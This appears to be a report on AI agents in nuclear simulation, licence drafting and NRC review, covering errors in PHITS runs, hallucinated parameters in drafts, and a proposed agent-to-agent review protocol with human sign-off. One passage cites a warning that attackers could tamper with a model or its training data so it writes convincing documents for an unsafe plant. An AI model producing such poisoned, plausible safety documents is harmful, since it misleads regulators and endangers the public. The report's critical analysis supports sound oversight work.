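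### Simulations that run but are wrong

The clearest evidence on such errors comes from Monte Carlo codes, which follow simulated particles one by one through random collisions. In *PHITSBench*, Ji and Boriskina (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on PHITS, a Monte Carlo code for radiation shielding, detectors and similar problems. In 86 of the tasks, the model had to write a complete input file from a description, and the researchers compared its output with a reference simulation.

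The model solved none of the 86 tasks without help, and 57% with the manual and a guide to PHITS's rules. Two agents that could also run the code and repair their files solved 66% and 73%. The less successful agent failed 29 tasks, although its file ran in 25 of them. Most often, it had set PHITS to record the wrong quantity or record it incorrectly. In four of the 29 failures, GPT-5.4 had solved the task in one attempt, and the agent's repairs broke a correct file.

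In *Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations*, Sato, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) found similar errors with newer models. They gave agents five PHITS tasks and ran each ten times. All 50 runs finished normally, with no unresolved geometry errors.

One task was to find how thick a polyethylene shield must be to reduce the dose rate from a neutron source to 5 microsieverts an hour. Eight runs gave 29 cm and two gave 26 cm. The 26 cm shields were too thin because those runs left out the gamma rays that hydrogen emits when it captures neutrons. In another task, two runs gave about a third of the correct detector count because the radiation source lay exactly on a surface of the model. The PHITS manual warns against this, but neither agent found the warning. The team did not design the runs to measure reliability, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

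The same kind of error is easy to make in a reactor model. In AutoSAM's third case, sodium enters the core at 628 kelvin, or 355°C. An agent that misread the unit could enter 628°C. Sodium doesn't boil until about 880°C, so the code would probably still run.

Default settings are harder to notice because they don't appear in the file. In one PHITS task, the agent left out a keyword, so the code recorded nuclear reactions instead of the ionisation the user had asked for. Many heat-transfer codes treat a surface as perfectly insulated unless the file specifies otherwise. If an agent leaves out the heat loss from a molten salt pipe, the simulation may not show the salt freezing.

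An invented material property can look as reasonable as a real one. Suppose a rod of uranium dioxide fuel produces 20 kilowatts per metre. If its thermal conductivity is 3 watts per metre per degree, its centre is about 530 degrees hotter than its surface. Using an invented value of 4 reduces the calculated difference to about 400 degrees, which makes the centre appear about 130 degrees cooler than it is.

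If an agent leaves a possible accident out of its safety analysis, no file will show that it is missing. It could simulate a pump failure, a broken pipe and a loss of power without error, yet omit a blocked fuel channel.

### Tests that expose these errors

No single test catches all of these errors, so engineers need several that can fail in different ways.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
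|---|---|---|
| Trace each value and unit to a source document | Misread units, invented properties | Errors in the document |
| List every setting left at its default | Unintended boundary conditions | Poor choices that the agent made explicitly |
| Check that mass and energy balance | Missing heat, broken connections | Wrong conductivity, uneven flow |
| Estimate the main result by hand | Large errors in any input | Errors smaller than the estimate's uncertainty |
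| Repeat with a finer mesh and shorter time steps | Numerical error | Wrong data or equations |
| Run a known benchmark | Wrong physics options or outputs | Errors specific to the new design |
| Have someone else repeat the task | Choices that the request left open | Errors in shared sources |
| Compare the accidents with a separately prepared list | Omitted accidents | Events missing from both lists |

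An engineer can catch some of an agent's mistakes with a hand calculation that can take a few minutes. AutoSAM's third case adds 250 megawatts of heat to the core. If 1,250 kilograms of sodium flow through the core each second, the coolant should warm by about 157 degrees, because sodium needs about 1,270 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree. If the agent forgot to heat one of five equal channels, the mixed coolant would warm by only 126 degrees, and the engineer would see from the difference that something was missing.

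The same calculation would not reveal a channel with too little flow, because the total heat would still balance even though the fuel in that channel could overheat. It also would not reveal the invented conductivity, because in steady operation the same amount of heat leaves the fuel whatever the conductivity. The engineer would have to trace that number to its source.

Comparing an agent's results with known benchmarks can reveal that it calculated the wrong quantity. Ji and Boriskina gave their more successful agent four textbook problems and compared its results with reference data. Three agreed closely. In the fourth, the agent calculated lead's attenuation coefficient, the rate at which it weakens a gamma-ray beam, as 1.07 per centimetre instead of the reference value of 1.25, because it had counted scattered rays as part of the beam. Behind 10 cm of lead, the agent's value would make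 the calculated beam about six times as strong as the reference value would.

Repeating a task catches errors well when the errors are independent. If an engineer had got 26 cm from one of the ten polyethylene runs and picked another at random, the chance of a different answer would have been eight in nine. But both wrong answers came from the same agent, Codex, whose three runs gave 26, 29 and 26 cm, so taking the majority answer from those three would have led to the thinner shield. It is safer to start again from the original documents with a different model, or preferably with a person using a different code. If the results differ, someone has to find the physical reason.

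The reference answers need checking too. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test for agents in electrical engineering, treated any task that every agent failed as a possible fault in the test. This exposed a physics error in its scoring program. Checking the program against its reference answers could not have revealed the error, because those answers contained it too.

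## Drafting licence applications with AI

The NRC decides whether to license a reactor largely from documents. An applicant has to trace every figure in its safety analysis report to a calculation, drawing or test. One value, such as the reactor's power, can appear in many chapters that different people wrote months apart. Language models can produce text for these reports very quickly. Most of the tools for this use retrieval, in which software searches the applicant's own documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes from them.

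### From source documents to a signed application

*From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear of Idaho National Laboratory, describes the procedure in detail. They used it for a real licensing task, the safety analysis report of the AGN-201M, a research reactor at Idaho State University that produces about 5 watts of heat.

The team collected about 140 documents and recorded the status of each. The 2024 amendment to the safety report counted as active, the 2003 and 2021 versions as superseded, and NRC guidance as reference material. The software uses superseded documents only when the active ones don't contain enough evidence. Without this rule, a draft could quote a power limit that an amendment changed years ago.

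Next, the team mapped the documents to the contents the NRC requires. NRC guidance for research reactors divides the report into sections and lists the topics each one must cover. For every section, the team wrote a template with those topics, search hints and a list of systems the reactor doesn't have. Without that list, a model may describe an emergency core cooling system for a reactor that has none, because the guidance discusses emergency core cooling at length.

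The software splits each document at its headings and labels every passage, table and figure with its document, page and section. It then runs two searches. One compares meanings, so a query about coolant pressure can find a passage that describes it in different words. The other looks for exact words, which works better for regulation numbers and parameter names. The software merges the two rankings, giving the exact-word search 1.5 times the weight of the other.

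Before any writing starts, the analyst sees which required topics have no evidence. The model then drafts the section, with instructions to cite a passage for every factual claim and to insert a marker wherever the passages don't cover a topic. A further check flags sentences that don't resemble any retrieved passage, and a second language model can assess them. Once all the sections are drafted, another program looks for quantities that have different values in different places. It compares the text and ignores units, so it would also flag 500 psi and 3.45 MPa, which are the same pressure.

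People still find missing documents, decide which of two conflicting values is right, correct the text and check it again. An authorised officer of the applicant then signs the application under oath.

The pilot produced a first draft of all 53 sections in about 90 minutes. The draft contained 201 markers for missing information, spread across 28 of the 47 sections that the model wrote. Mandelli and colleagues count these markers as a benefit, because a human author who lacks a document may hide the gap in fluent prose. The program that compares values found three inconsistencies. In one, two chapters gave different thermal powers because one source used a limit from before an amendment.

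The draft also had four critical factual errors. In one section, the model described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. In another, it left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide in polyethylene. Both times, the search had returned general NRC guidance on other types of reactor. The team corrected these and other faults by adjusting the templates and redrafting nine sections.

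A review after the run found the fuel errors. The check for unsupported sentences does little to catch such errors, because a sentence about highly enriched fuel closely resembles a source passage on the same subject. A citation shows where a statement came from, but someone who knows the reactor still has to decide whether the source applies to it.

### The Gordian demonstration

The most widely reported test of AI drafting used Gordian, a tool from the New York company Everstar. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on March 26 that Gordian had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, which typically takes a team four to six weeks. The other partners were INL, Argonne and Microsoft. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* also lists the NRC as a collaborator, but DOE's announcement does not.

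The task was to convert a safety analysis, which a developer writes for DOE when testing a reactor under its authority, into the documents the NRC expects for a commercial licence. Such conversions may become more common, since the NRC finalised a rule in October that lets applicants use data from government demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*).

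Gordian produced chapter 5 of an application for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The design belongs to the National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC), a DOE programme at INL. Gordian worked mainly from three documents written by human experts: the preliminary safety analysis for the generic reactor, the safety analysis for the INL site, and the one for DOME, an INL facility for testing small reactors. It could also search the NRC's document database and federal regulations. Much of the safety reasoning therefore existed before the one-day run.

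Experts also wrote "skill modules", structured instructions for each step. The modules limited the model to claims it could cite, matched the source material to NRC requirements, specified the contents of each section and added self-checks. The one-day figure covers generating the document, so it presumably excludes the time spent writing the modules, which later projects could reuse.

An expert then evaluated the document for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the reviewer found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is normally the first issued version of an engineering document, with later revisions expected. Reaching that standard in one day is a good result, but the revisions still have to be done. Everstar (2026) was more enthusiastic, reporting that expert reviewers praised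 the output's quality, rigor and depth.

The chapter was incomplete because its source documents were incomplete. A preliminary safety analysis omits values that the designers haven't settled, and Gordian had no proper way to supply them. The spokesperson attributed the gaps to the inputs rather than the tool, which seems fair, since filling them with typical values from other reactors would have been worse. Gordian also identified missing and inconsistent information in the source documents. DOE considers this an advantage over manual drafting, in which such problems can go unnoticed through several rounds of review.

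### Safety limits and operating ranges

More worryingly, Gordian did not reliably distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, helium might normally leave the core of a gas reactor at 730 to 750°C, with an automatic shutdown at 780°C and a safety limit of 850°C. The gaps between these temperatures allow for instrument errors and for further heating before the shutdown takes effect.

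If a draft gave 850°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the plant at its safety limit without breaking the stated rules, and any small disturbance would push the temperature over that limit. The accident analysis would no longer apply either. An accident that raises the temperature by 80°C would reach at most 830°C from the real operating range, but could reach 930°C from the false one.

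The opposite mistake would be costly but less dangerous. If the draft gave 750°C as the safety limit, a harmless rise to 755°C would count as a violation. Under NRC rules, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down and cannot restart until the NRC authorises it.

Both numbers are real and would appear in the source documents, so a reviewer who only checks that 850°C is on the cited page would accept the sentence. The reviewer also has to check what the number refers to. This weakness is hard to reconcile with the Department of Energy's statement that Gordian's design ensures its output is "computed and verified, not inferred".

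### What the demonstration left unmeasured

DOE did not publish an error rate. If the chapter contained 1,000 factual statements and 99% were correct, ten would be wrong, and the reviewer would not know which ones.

The announcement also doesn't give the time needed for review and correction. At half an hour a page, checking 208 pages against their sources would take one person 104 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks. A human draft needs checking too, but its writers have already worked with the sources and can explain their choices. A fair comparison would count all the hours from the first document to a version the applicant is willing to sign, including time spent on instructions.

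The test used public source documents and a generic reactor, so it did not involve a company's confidential design. Because there was no applicant, the NRC had no application to accept or reject.

DOE plans a pilot that would use approved safety analyses from willing participants in a secure computing environment. It also plans a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, an agent that checks drafts against NRC guidance, and a rubric for grading Gordian's performance. The approved analyses would give DOE a reference for checking the output, which the March test lacked. The pilot would be more useful if a human team converted the same documents and DOE counted the errors and hours for both the team and Gordian.

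There is less evidence from real applications. Neither DOE nor Everstar named a filed application with AI-drafted chapters when they announced the test. Mandelli and colleagues describe how they drafted the Idaho State report, a real licensing document, but not how the NRC received it. Nucleation Capital's *NRC expedites Part 70 license application from Radiant Nuclear* (2026) reported that the reactor developer Aalo Atomics cut its permitting workload by 92% with Microsoft's AI tools, saving an estimated $80 million a year. Permitting covers more than writing, so drafting may account for only part of these savings.

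### Microsoft's drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory

INL's own test of a Microsoft tool gives a better idea of what can go wrong. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using a pre-release version to draft the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME with a hypothetical gas reactor inside. The tool divides the work among agents that coordinate, research, write and review.

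The design document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a given pressure. The draft gave the limit as 10,500, almost twice as much, and none of the sources supported that figure.

Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found that it mentioned emergency core cooling and boric acid control, neither of which is a credited feature of this reactor. They also found that it gave a power of 600 megawatts, although DOME can host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. Some passages summarised what a section should contain instead of providing that content, and the text included pieces of the agents' conversations with each other.

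Some of these faults had simple causes. The document search software could not read tables or images, which contained many of the parameters, and the check for consistency across the whole document wasn't working. The language model was GPT-4o, from 2024, because nothing newer than the GPT-4 series had yet been approved for INL's government cloud.

The team also gave two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same prompt for one section. Both reported the leakage limit correctly. On a five-point scale covering accuracy, technical detail, completeness and citations, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks. One section is a small sample, but the results suggest that better models avoid many of the obvious errors. GPT-5.2 still left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, and checking each sentence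 for accuracy would not reveal that omission.

The search settings also affected the errors. When the team accepted passages with relevance scores as low as 20%, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, that had no clear basis in the project's documents. When the team required a score of 100%, the draft stayed close to the sources but omitted real details, including the wind and snow loads on the building.

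Despite the faults, the analysts estimated that starting from the draft would take about half as long as writing the chapter by hand. Nobody timed the work, and the team had no approved chapter in the same format to compare with the draft. Sinha Roy and colleagues describe the 50% saving as validated through expert review, which is too strong a claim for an estimate. In its March announcement, DOE cited an NRIC study for possible cuts of up to 50% in both document preparation and regulatory review, but the test of the Microsoft tool covered only preparation. INL plans to use AI drafting next on LOTUS, another NRIC test facility, where it could measure the hours spent on a live project.

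### Atomic Canyon's search tools

Atomic Canyon has concentrated on the earlier steps of the procedure, finding the right documents and passages. The company trained its FERMI models on 53 million pages of nuclear documents using a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Its Neutron platform answers plant staff's questions from the plant's own records. Its first commercial installation, at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, was announced in November 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

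In August 2026, the company and several industry groups released a second product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, to member plants across the US. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way for operators to navigate large collections of documents. The release followed a six-month pilot that included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors.

An engineer who uses a search tool can read the records it returns before writing anything, so a wrong answer is easier to catch than a wrong sentence in a long, finished chapter. A missed record is harder to notice. If the search doesn't return a commitment that the plant made to the NRC in 1994, for example, the engineer may draft a licence amendment that contradicts it.

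Atomic Canyon also wants to help license new plants. In July 2025 it agreed with Oak Ridge to combine detailed simulations with AI that automates parts of the review process, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*. Everstar sells search as well as drafting. It reports that Gordian beat popular models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on correctness and retrieval, in a comparison it ran itself.

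### Keeping application documents confidential

A real application contains trade secrets, export-controlled information and sometimes details of the plant's security. Applicants often give the NRC a complete version and a public version with the confidential parts removed. A drafting tool that searches all the files could copy a component's confidential dimensions into a chapter meant for publication, so each source passage needs a confidentiality label as well as a page number.

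Retrieval helps to some extent because the company can keep its documents in a database it controls instead of training a model on them. But the model still receives the retrieved passages, so it has to run somewhere that the company, and in some cases the government, considers secure. This can limit the choice of models. INL's secure cloud restricted the team to a model that performed much worse than those available elsewhere.

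When INL connected the Microsoft tool to its engineering database, it made the tool pass on each user's login. The database could then treat each request as coming from that user, instead of giving the tool general access to everything.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) warn of greater dangers. Attackers could extract reactor or enrichment data that would help a country build nuclear weapons. They could also tamper with a model or its training data so that it produces convincing documents for an unsafe plant. Running the model on private servers reduces the first risk more than the second, because a company can unknowingly install a compromised model on its own computers.

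### Is writing part of the safety work?

The main objection in *Fission for Algorithms* would apply even if the tools were secure. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing exists to make the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that the documents are a means to that end. An engineer who has to explain why the core stays cool after a pump fails may find that nobody has calculated the case with a valve stuck shut. If a model writes the explanation from existing reports, the engineer may never have to think it through.

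Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that the tools save time. They expect that reviewing AI-written text carefully enough would probably take longer than writing the document without AI, because the text can appear to comply with the rules but contain subtle errors, and people tend to trust such text too much. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and NASA researchers who warned that automating safety arguments could "set the human up to fail".

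The evidence for the claim about time is fairly weak. The programmers used tools from early 2025 and were writing software, not converting safety documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but it measured what the models could recall without consulting documents. INL's analysts considered the actual task and expected to save time even with a draft that had serious errors, though their estimate could be wrong.

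Supporters of the tools reply that experts still do the thinking, but after the first draft is written. DOE says it wants AI to write drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Axios that people perform the final validation and that AI helps the builder and the regulator find gaps in the safety analysis. The 201 gap markers in the Idaho State draft support his claim that AI helps find gaps.

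This reply is most convincing for conversions like the Gordian test, where experts had already written a safety analysis and the new document mostly rearranged it. It is less convincing when the AI draft is the first attempt at the analysis. Sinha Roy and colleagues mention as an advantage that the people who produced the DOME chapter were not nuclear safety specialists. Guerra and Khlaaf would regard that as the problem, because the specialists then see the argument only as reviewers, after someone else has chosen its structure.

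The software inserts gap markers only for topics on its list of required contents. That list is based on older designs, so it may omit a hazard found in a new kind of reactor. Engineers would be more likely to notice the hazard if they wrote the list of hazards and the main safety argument themselves, then used a model for the plant descriptions, cross-references and format conversions.

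## Using AI in the regulator's review

The NRC has fewer people to read applicants' documents than it did two years ago. According to *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. A May 2025 executive order also required the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions.

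The NRC has begun to use AI in its own work, cautiously so far. Researchers at Argonne and INL want to go much further. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents for the applicant and the regulator settle many review questions between themselves.

### What NRC staff use now

The agency's main tool is SimplifAI, a chatbot it launched in August 2025. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model and draws its answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

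The NRC's January 2026 public inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, has four entries. Two are for tools that staff already use, SimplifAI and Microsoft Copilot, and the other two are for access to models from several companies, which was still in preparation. Many federal agencies list hundreds of uses, but Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March that each NRC entry combines many smaller uses, most of them pilots. She also said the agency was testing outside models only on public data.

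Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how NRC staff use SimplifAI in real reviews of power uprates, which are licence changes that let an existing plant produce more power. A review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 NRC branches, which aim to finish in under 12 months. Staff work with versions of SimplifAI called Companions, each with fixed instructions, a curated set of documents and prepared prompts.

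Project managers use a Companion for the acceptance review, in which the NRC checks that an application has the required contents before experts study it in detail. The Companion also writes a one-page summary of the plant and the proposed changes. Technical reviewers are testing another version on current applications. This version compares each one with earlier applications, checks it against questions the NRC asked in past reviews and finds the relevant parts of the plant's existing licence. The past questions should help a new reviewer notice an omission the NRC has seen before, but not a problem that no earlier plant had.

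The project managers' prompt that matters most for safety asks the Companion to sort each section of an application into one of three bins under the NRC's "graded approach", which matches the depth of a review to the importance of the subject. If the tool puts a section in the wrong bin, experts may look at it only briefly, yet Nakanishi groups this sorting with routine administrative tasks. The prompt also asks for the criterion behind each choice, so a project manager can at least check the reasoning.

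Outside power uprates, NRC staff have piloted the agency's internal AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant and used Copilot in licensing reviews. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) also includes using AI for first drafts of documents, inspection planning and reviews of advanced reactors that repeat an earlier design. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) describes plans to pilot AI agents in 2026.

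The NRC says it does not use AI in place of professional judgment or legal interpretation. Under the strategic plan, the agency approves each new use based on its relevance and risk, and manages the risks with a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Flanders promised performance measures for each goal but had not set them when the plan came out in September 2025.

The NRC's new AI strategy is due soon. In September, Wilkinson reported in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (2026) that the agency was merging its boards for AI, data and investment, and that Caroline Carusone had taken over as chief AI officer in June. The NRC has since begun to call the same systems "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the new name (NRC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

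### Has AI cut months from reviews?

In June 2026, Sall said that AI was cutting months off the NRC's reviews (Graham, 2026), but it isn't clear which reviews became shorter or how the saving was measured. The figure would differ depending on whether the NRC compared a finished review with its own published estimate, a similar review from a few years earlier, or a guess at how long the work would have taken without AI.

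The NRC has also changed a lot besides its software. Its staff now draft safety evaluations early in a review, and it takes at least 15% off the time and resource estimates it publishes when it accepts an application, which is at least three months off a 20-month review. For changes to operating reactors' licences, Dave and colleagues cite NRC figures showing that process improvements without AI cut schedules by 40% and staff hours by 35%.

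Only two months after SimplifAI's launch, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credited the NRC with shorter reviews and attributed them to improvements that left the substance of the evaluations unchanged. The substance may change too, because the NRC has proposed narrowing its environmental reviews, which would make some reviews shorter because they cover less. The proposal is part of an overhaul of the NRC's rules. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the overhaul to continue well into that year.

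AI has probably saved some time, since a reviewer can spend hours looking for a precedent in decades of documents. But most of the NRC's uses were still pilots in March, and in September Carusone said she hoped to hear a year later that reviewers were finding information faster. It would be surprising if AI alone had already cut months from reviews. To show such a saving, the NRC would have to record the hours staff spend on comparable reviews with and without the tools.

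### NuScale's review

The usual example of a slow and expensive review is NuScale's. The company applied at the end of 2016 to have a small water-cooled reactor certified. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020. Dave and colleagues report that NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the application, and that the review generated over 4,000 questions.

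They attribute much of the cost to the steps each question goes through. An NRC engineer drafts it, a branch chief reviews it and a senior office routes it to the applicant. The applicant then prepares an answer, which goes into the official record. A cycle typically takes 60 to 90 days, even for a simple question.

The NRC's study of the review, which the researchers cite, found other problems. NuScale redesigned the valves in its emergency core cooling system partway through, so staff had to repeat earlier work. NuScale and the staff also spent time debating which events were "credible" enough to need protection, because the term had no clear definition. Separate branches reviewed separate chapters, which made it harder to assess features that affect several parts of the plant. Faster messages would have shortened the wait between these steps, but NuScale would still have had to redesign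 the valves.

### How the Regulatory Context Protocol works

The researchers address this with the Regulatory Context Protocol, a set of rules for how agents on the two sides communicate. Each organisation runs its own agents on its own private documents, which the other side cannot search. The agents can exchange information only through a shared system, which adds every message to the docket, the official record of the application.

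Before two agents exchange anything substantive, each presents a machine-readable identity listing its role, the dockets it may work on and its permissions there, such as reading messages, sending them or opening a new line of questions.

Every message has a type from a fixed list. For example, a sender uses an "information request" to ask for a fact, while a formal RAI starts the applicant's response deadline. Because the type is in its own field, ordinary software can apply the right rule without interpreting the text. The sender must also label each message as public, proprietary, security-related or subject to the special controls on safeguards information. A cryptographic fingerprint reveals any later change to a document.

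Routine exchanges don't need approval, but authorised staff can watch them live and step in. A binding act, such as submitting an application, issuing a formal request for additional information or releasing a safety evaluation, can't take effect until a named person signs it cryptographically. Dave and colleagues call this signature a "human on the loop" checkpoint, but a required sign-off is usually called "human in the loop", and "human on the loop" usually means the kind of oversight that staff have over the routine exchanges.

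The log records who sent a statement and when, but not whether it is true, and a hallucination becomes permanent once signed. The researchers require agents to trace every claim in a binding entry to a source. If an agent can't, a person must write the entry. This helps with invented facts, but less with the use of real sources that don't apply, which caused the fuel errors in the Idaho State draft.

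A White House memorandum of April 2025 might also limit what the NRC's AI agents could do alone. It requires agencies to have human oversight, impact assessments and continuous monitoring for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant legal, material or safety effects. That definition may well cover an agent that decides whether an applicant has answered a safety question adequately, but probably not a chatbot that finds a document for a reviewer.

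### What counts as a routine question

Dave and colleagues analysed 1,236 documents from the NRC's public database to find out how much of a review AI agents could handle. The documents came from applications for advanced reactors, including those of NuScale, X-energy and Kairos. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled each document by subject, type, the action it called for and whether anything was blocking progress.

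Responses to RAIs made up 69% of the documents. Structural engineering was the most common subject, with 647 documents, followed by the flow of heat and coolant with 606. The model found no blocking issue in 95% of documents. The other 5% were waiting for something external, such as NRC guidance or a supplier's data.

The researchers call the 95% the target for automation and suggest that a substantial fraction of RAIs are clarifications that agents could settle. The "unblocked" label doesn't support that, because it means only that nobody is waiting for outside information. An engineer may have all the information needed for a new pipe-break analysis and still take a month to do it. Most of the documents were also finished responses, which an applicant can send only after resolving anything that blocked them. The researchers also don't report having people check a sample of the labels.

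The paper's own cost model gives a very different picture of the questions. Dave and colleagues sort them by difficulty into four groups.

| Type of question | Share | Hours of work per question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | Look up a design parameter |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | Revise a section using an established method |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | Reanalyse an accident |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | Develop acceptance criteria for a new technology |

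On these figures, nearly two-thirds of questions need at least 120 hours of work, and only 12% are simple requests for facts.

### The mock review

The team tested the protocol on a hypothetical application for PRO-AID, Argonne software that looks for equipment faults by comparing sensor readings with a physical model. The application covered using PRO-AID on a system that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. The team also built the agents for both sides.

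In one exchange, two rounds that together took less than two minutes, the regulator's agent asked how the software decides that something has changed. The applicant's agent replied that it tests windows of 100 readings, taken once a second, with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a fault. The regulator's agent then asked how quickly the software would detect realistic faults, and whether anyone had validated the error rates. The applicant's agent replied that the software would detect a gradual blockage in about five minutes and a failing pump in two minutes, and that 10,000 simulated runs had given error rates below 1%. The matter was then logged as resolved.

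A human expert might not have closed the question so soon. The applicant's agent also said that the settings would keep false alarms below one a day. But a day contains 864 windows of 100 seconds, so if each one counts as a test, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about nine false alarms a day. This may have a good explanation, such as a rule that the system must detect a problem in several windows before it sounds an alarm, but the regulator's agent didn't ask for one. It also didn't ask how fast the blockage was growing, which affects how long a gradual change takes to detect.

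The second exchange went better and exposed a real gap in the application. The regulator's agent asked how the applicant had tested the software, and learned that the formal documents were still under revision. After a follow-up question, the applicant's agent disclosed that the test reports were incomplete and had not been through independent quality assurance. The regulator's agent then drafted a formal RAI asking for the software requirements and design, the validation reports and an uncertainty analysis. The draft cited the history of the earlier requests as its justification.

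The demonstration ended where an NRC reviewer would approve the RAI, so it didn't measure how long reviewers need to check such a draft or how often they would reject it. It also included no question that required new engineering analysis.

NRC staff already have faster ways to get answers from applicants than the 60-to-90-day cycle. As Dave and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper, staff examine calculations and discuss them with applicants in regulatory audits, which reduce the number of RAIs. Staff can also send a short request to confirm a simple fact. A fair test would compare the agents' two-minute exchange with these methods.

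### The time model

Dave and colleagues estimate that a review with 4,000 questions would take 15 months under the protocol, compared with 42 months for a conventional review. They estimate that it would take 21 months if each side used AI agents but still communicated through the existing formal process.

The slowest group sets the length of the whole review, and in their calculation that group is the novel questions. There are 291 of these. The researchers assume that 252 are independent of each other, so the two sides can work on them in parallel. Each needs 15 days of physics calculations, which language models can't speed up. The answers then wait for experts, who can review three a day, so the queue takes 252/3 = 84 days. Sending messages between the organisations adds 5 days:

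15 + 84 + 5 = 104 days

The other 39 questions form chains in which each question depends on the answer to the one before. Each chain has six steps, and each step takes 15 days of calculation, 7 days of human review and 5 days of routing:

6 × (15 + 7 + 5) = 162 days

Adding the two, converting to months and allowing six months for work before the application gives the total:

(104 + 162)/30 + 6 = 14.9 months

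The researchers assume that routing takes 30 days without the protocol and 5 days with it. Without it, the two parts take 129 and 312 days, and the total is 20.7 months. All the time the protocol saves comes from cutting 25 days of routing seven times, once for the parallel questions and six times for the chains, which adds up to 175 days, or 5.8 months. The model doesn't include any time saved by better questions or answers.

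The result depends heavily on the number of expert reviews a day, which Dave and colleagues estimated from the NRC's overall capacity. If experts could review only one novel answer a day, the queue would take 252 days instead of 84, and the total would rise to 20.5 months, almost the same as for agents without the protocol at the original review rate.

A shortage of experts would probably slow the other reviews too. About 2,120 complex questions can be reviewed in parallel, and the researchers assume a rate of 12.5 a day. If that rate also fell to a third, the complex questions would become the slowest group and the review would take more than two years.

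| Expert reviews | With the protocol | Without the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Rates assumed in the paper | 14.9 months | 20.7 months |
| One novel review a day, other rates unchanged | 20.5 months | 26.3 months |
| Every rate cut to a third | 25.5 months | 29.5 months |

In the middle scenario of the cost model, each novel question still takes 108 hours of human work after automation. Completing three novel reviews a day would take 324 hours, or about 40 people working eight hours each, split between the applicant and the NRC. The complex questions would need about 50 more people. The NRC would have to find its share of these people while it reviews several other applications. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had not used two of the three powers that Congress gave it in 2024 to hire and keep staff.

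The formula also counts every day of the month as a working day. If experts worked five days a week, the 84-day queue would take about 118 days. The model leaves out rejected answers too. If reviewers sent back a quarter of the 252 parallel answers once, the 63 extra reviews would take another 21 days, not counting the time for new calculations.

Other assumptions are hard to quantify. The NRC would have to ask all the independent questions at the start, and the applicant would have to run 252 sets of calculations at the same time. In practice, reviewers think of new questions as they read the answers, and a design change like NuScale's can reopen questions that both sides thought were settled.

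The 42-month baseline doesn't come from the formula, so the model can't show why even agents without the protocol would halve the time. Some of that reduction may come from faster drafting, and some from the assumption that so many questions can run in parallel. The NRC could ask questions in parallel without AI. The NRC's actual review times since 2023, which a later section uses, are a better guide to today's baseline.

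### The cost model

The cost estimate covers only the labour spent on questions. Dave and colleagues multiply 4,000 questions by an average of 89 hours and a rate of $250 an hour, for a baseline of $89 million. They reduce the hours by the share of work they expect AI to replace. The protocol would lower the cost to between $21 million and $44 million, with a middle estimate of $28 million. Agents without the protocol would lower it to between $54 million and $74 million.

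NuScale's $500 million paid for far more than answering questions. The $89 million baseline corresponds to about 356,000 hours, less than a fifth of the 2 million hours NuScale spent. The $61 million saved in the middle scenario would be about 12% of what NuScale paid, even if all of it went to the applicant.

In the May slides *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) compared $28 million and 15 months with NuScale's $500 million and seven years, which makes the saving look like 94% of the cost and 82% of the time. Against the paper's own baseline, the savings are 68% of the cost and about 65% of the time. Only this second comparison measures the labour spent on questions against the same kind of labour.

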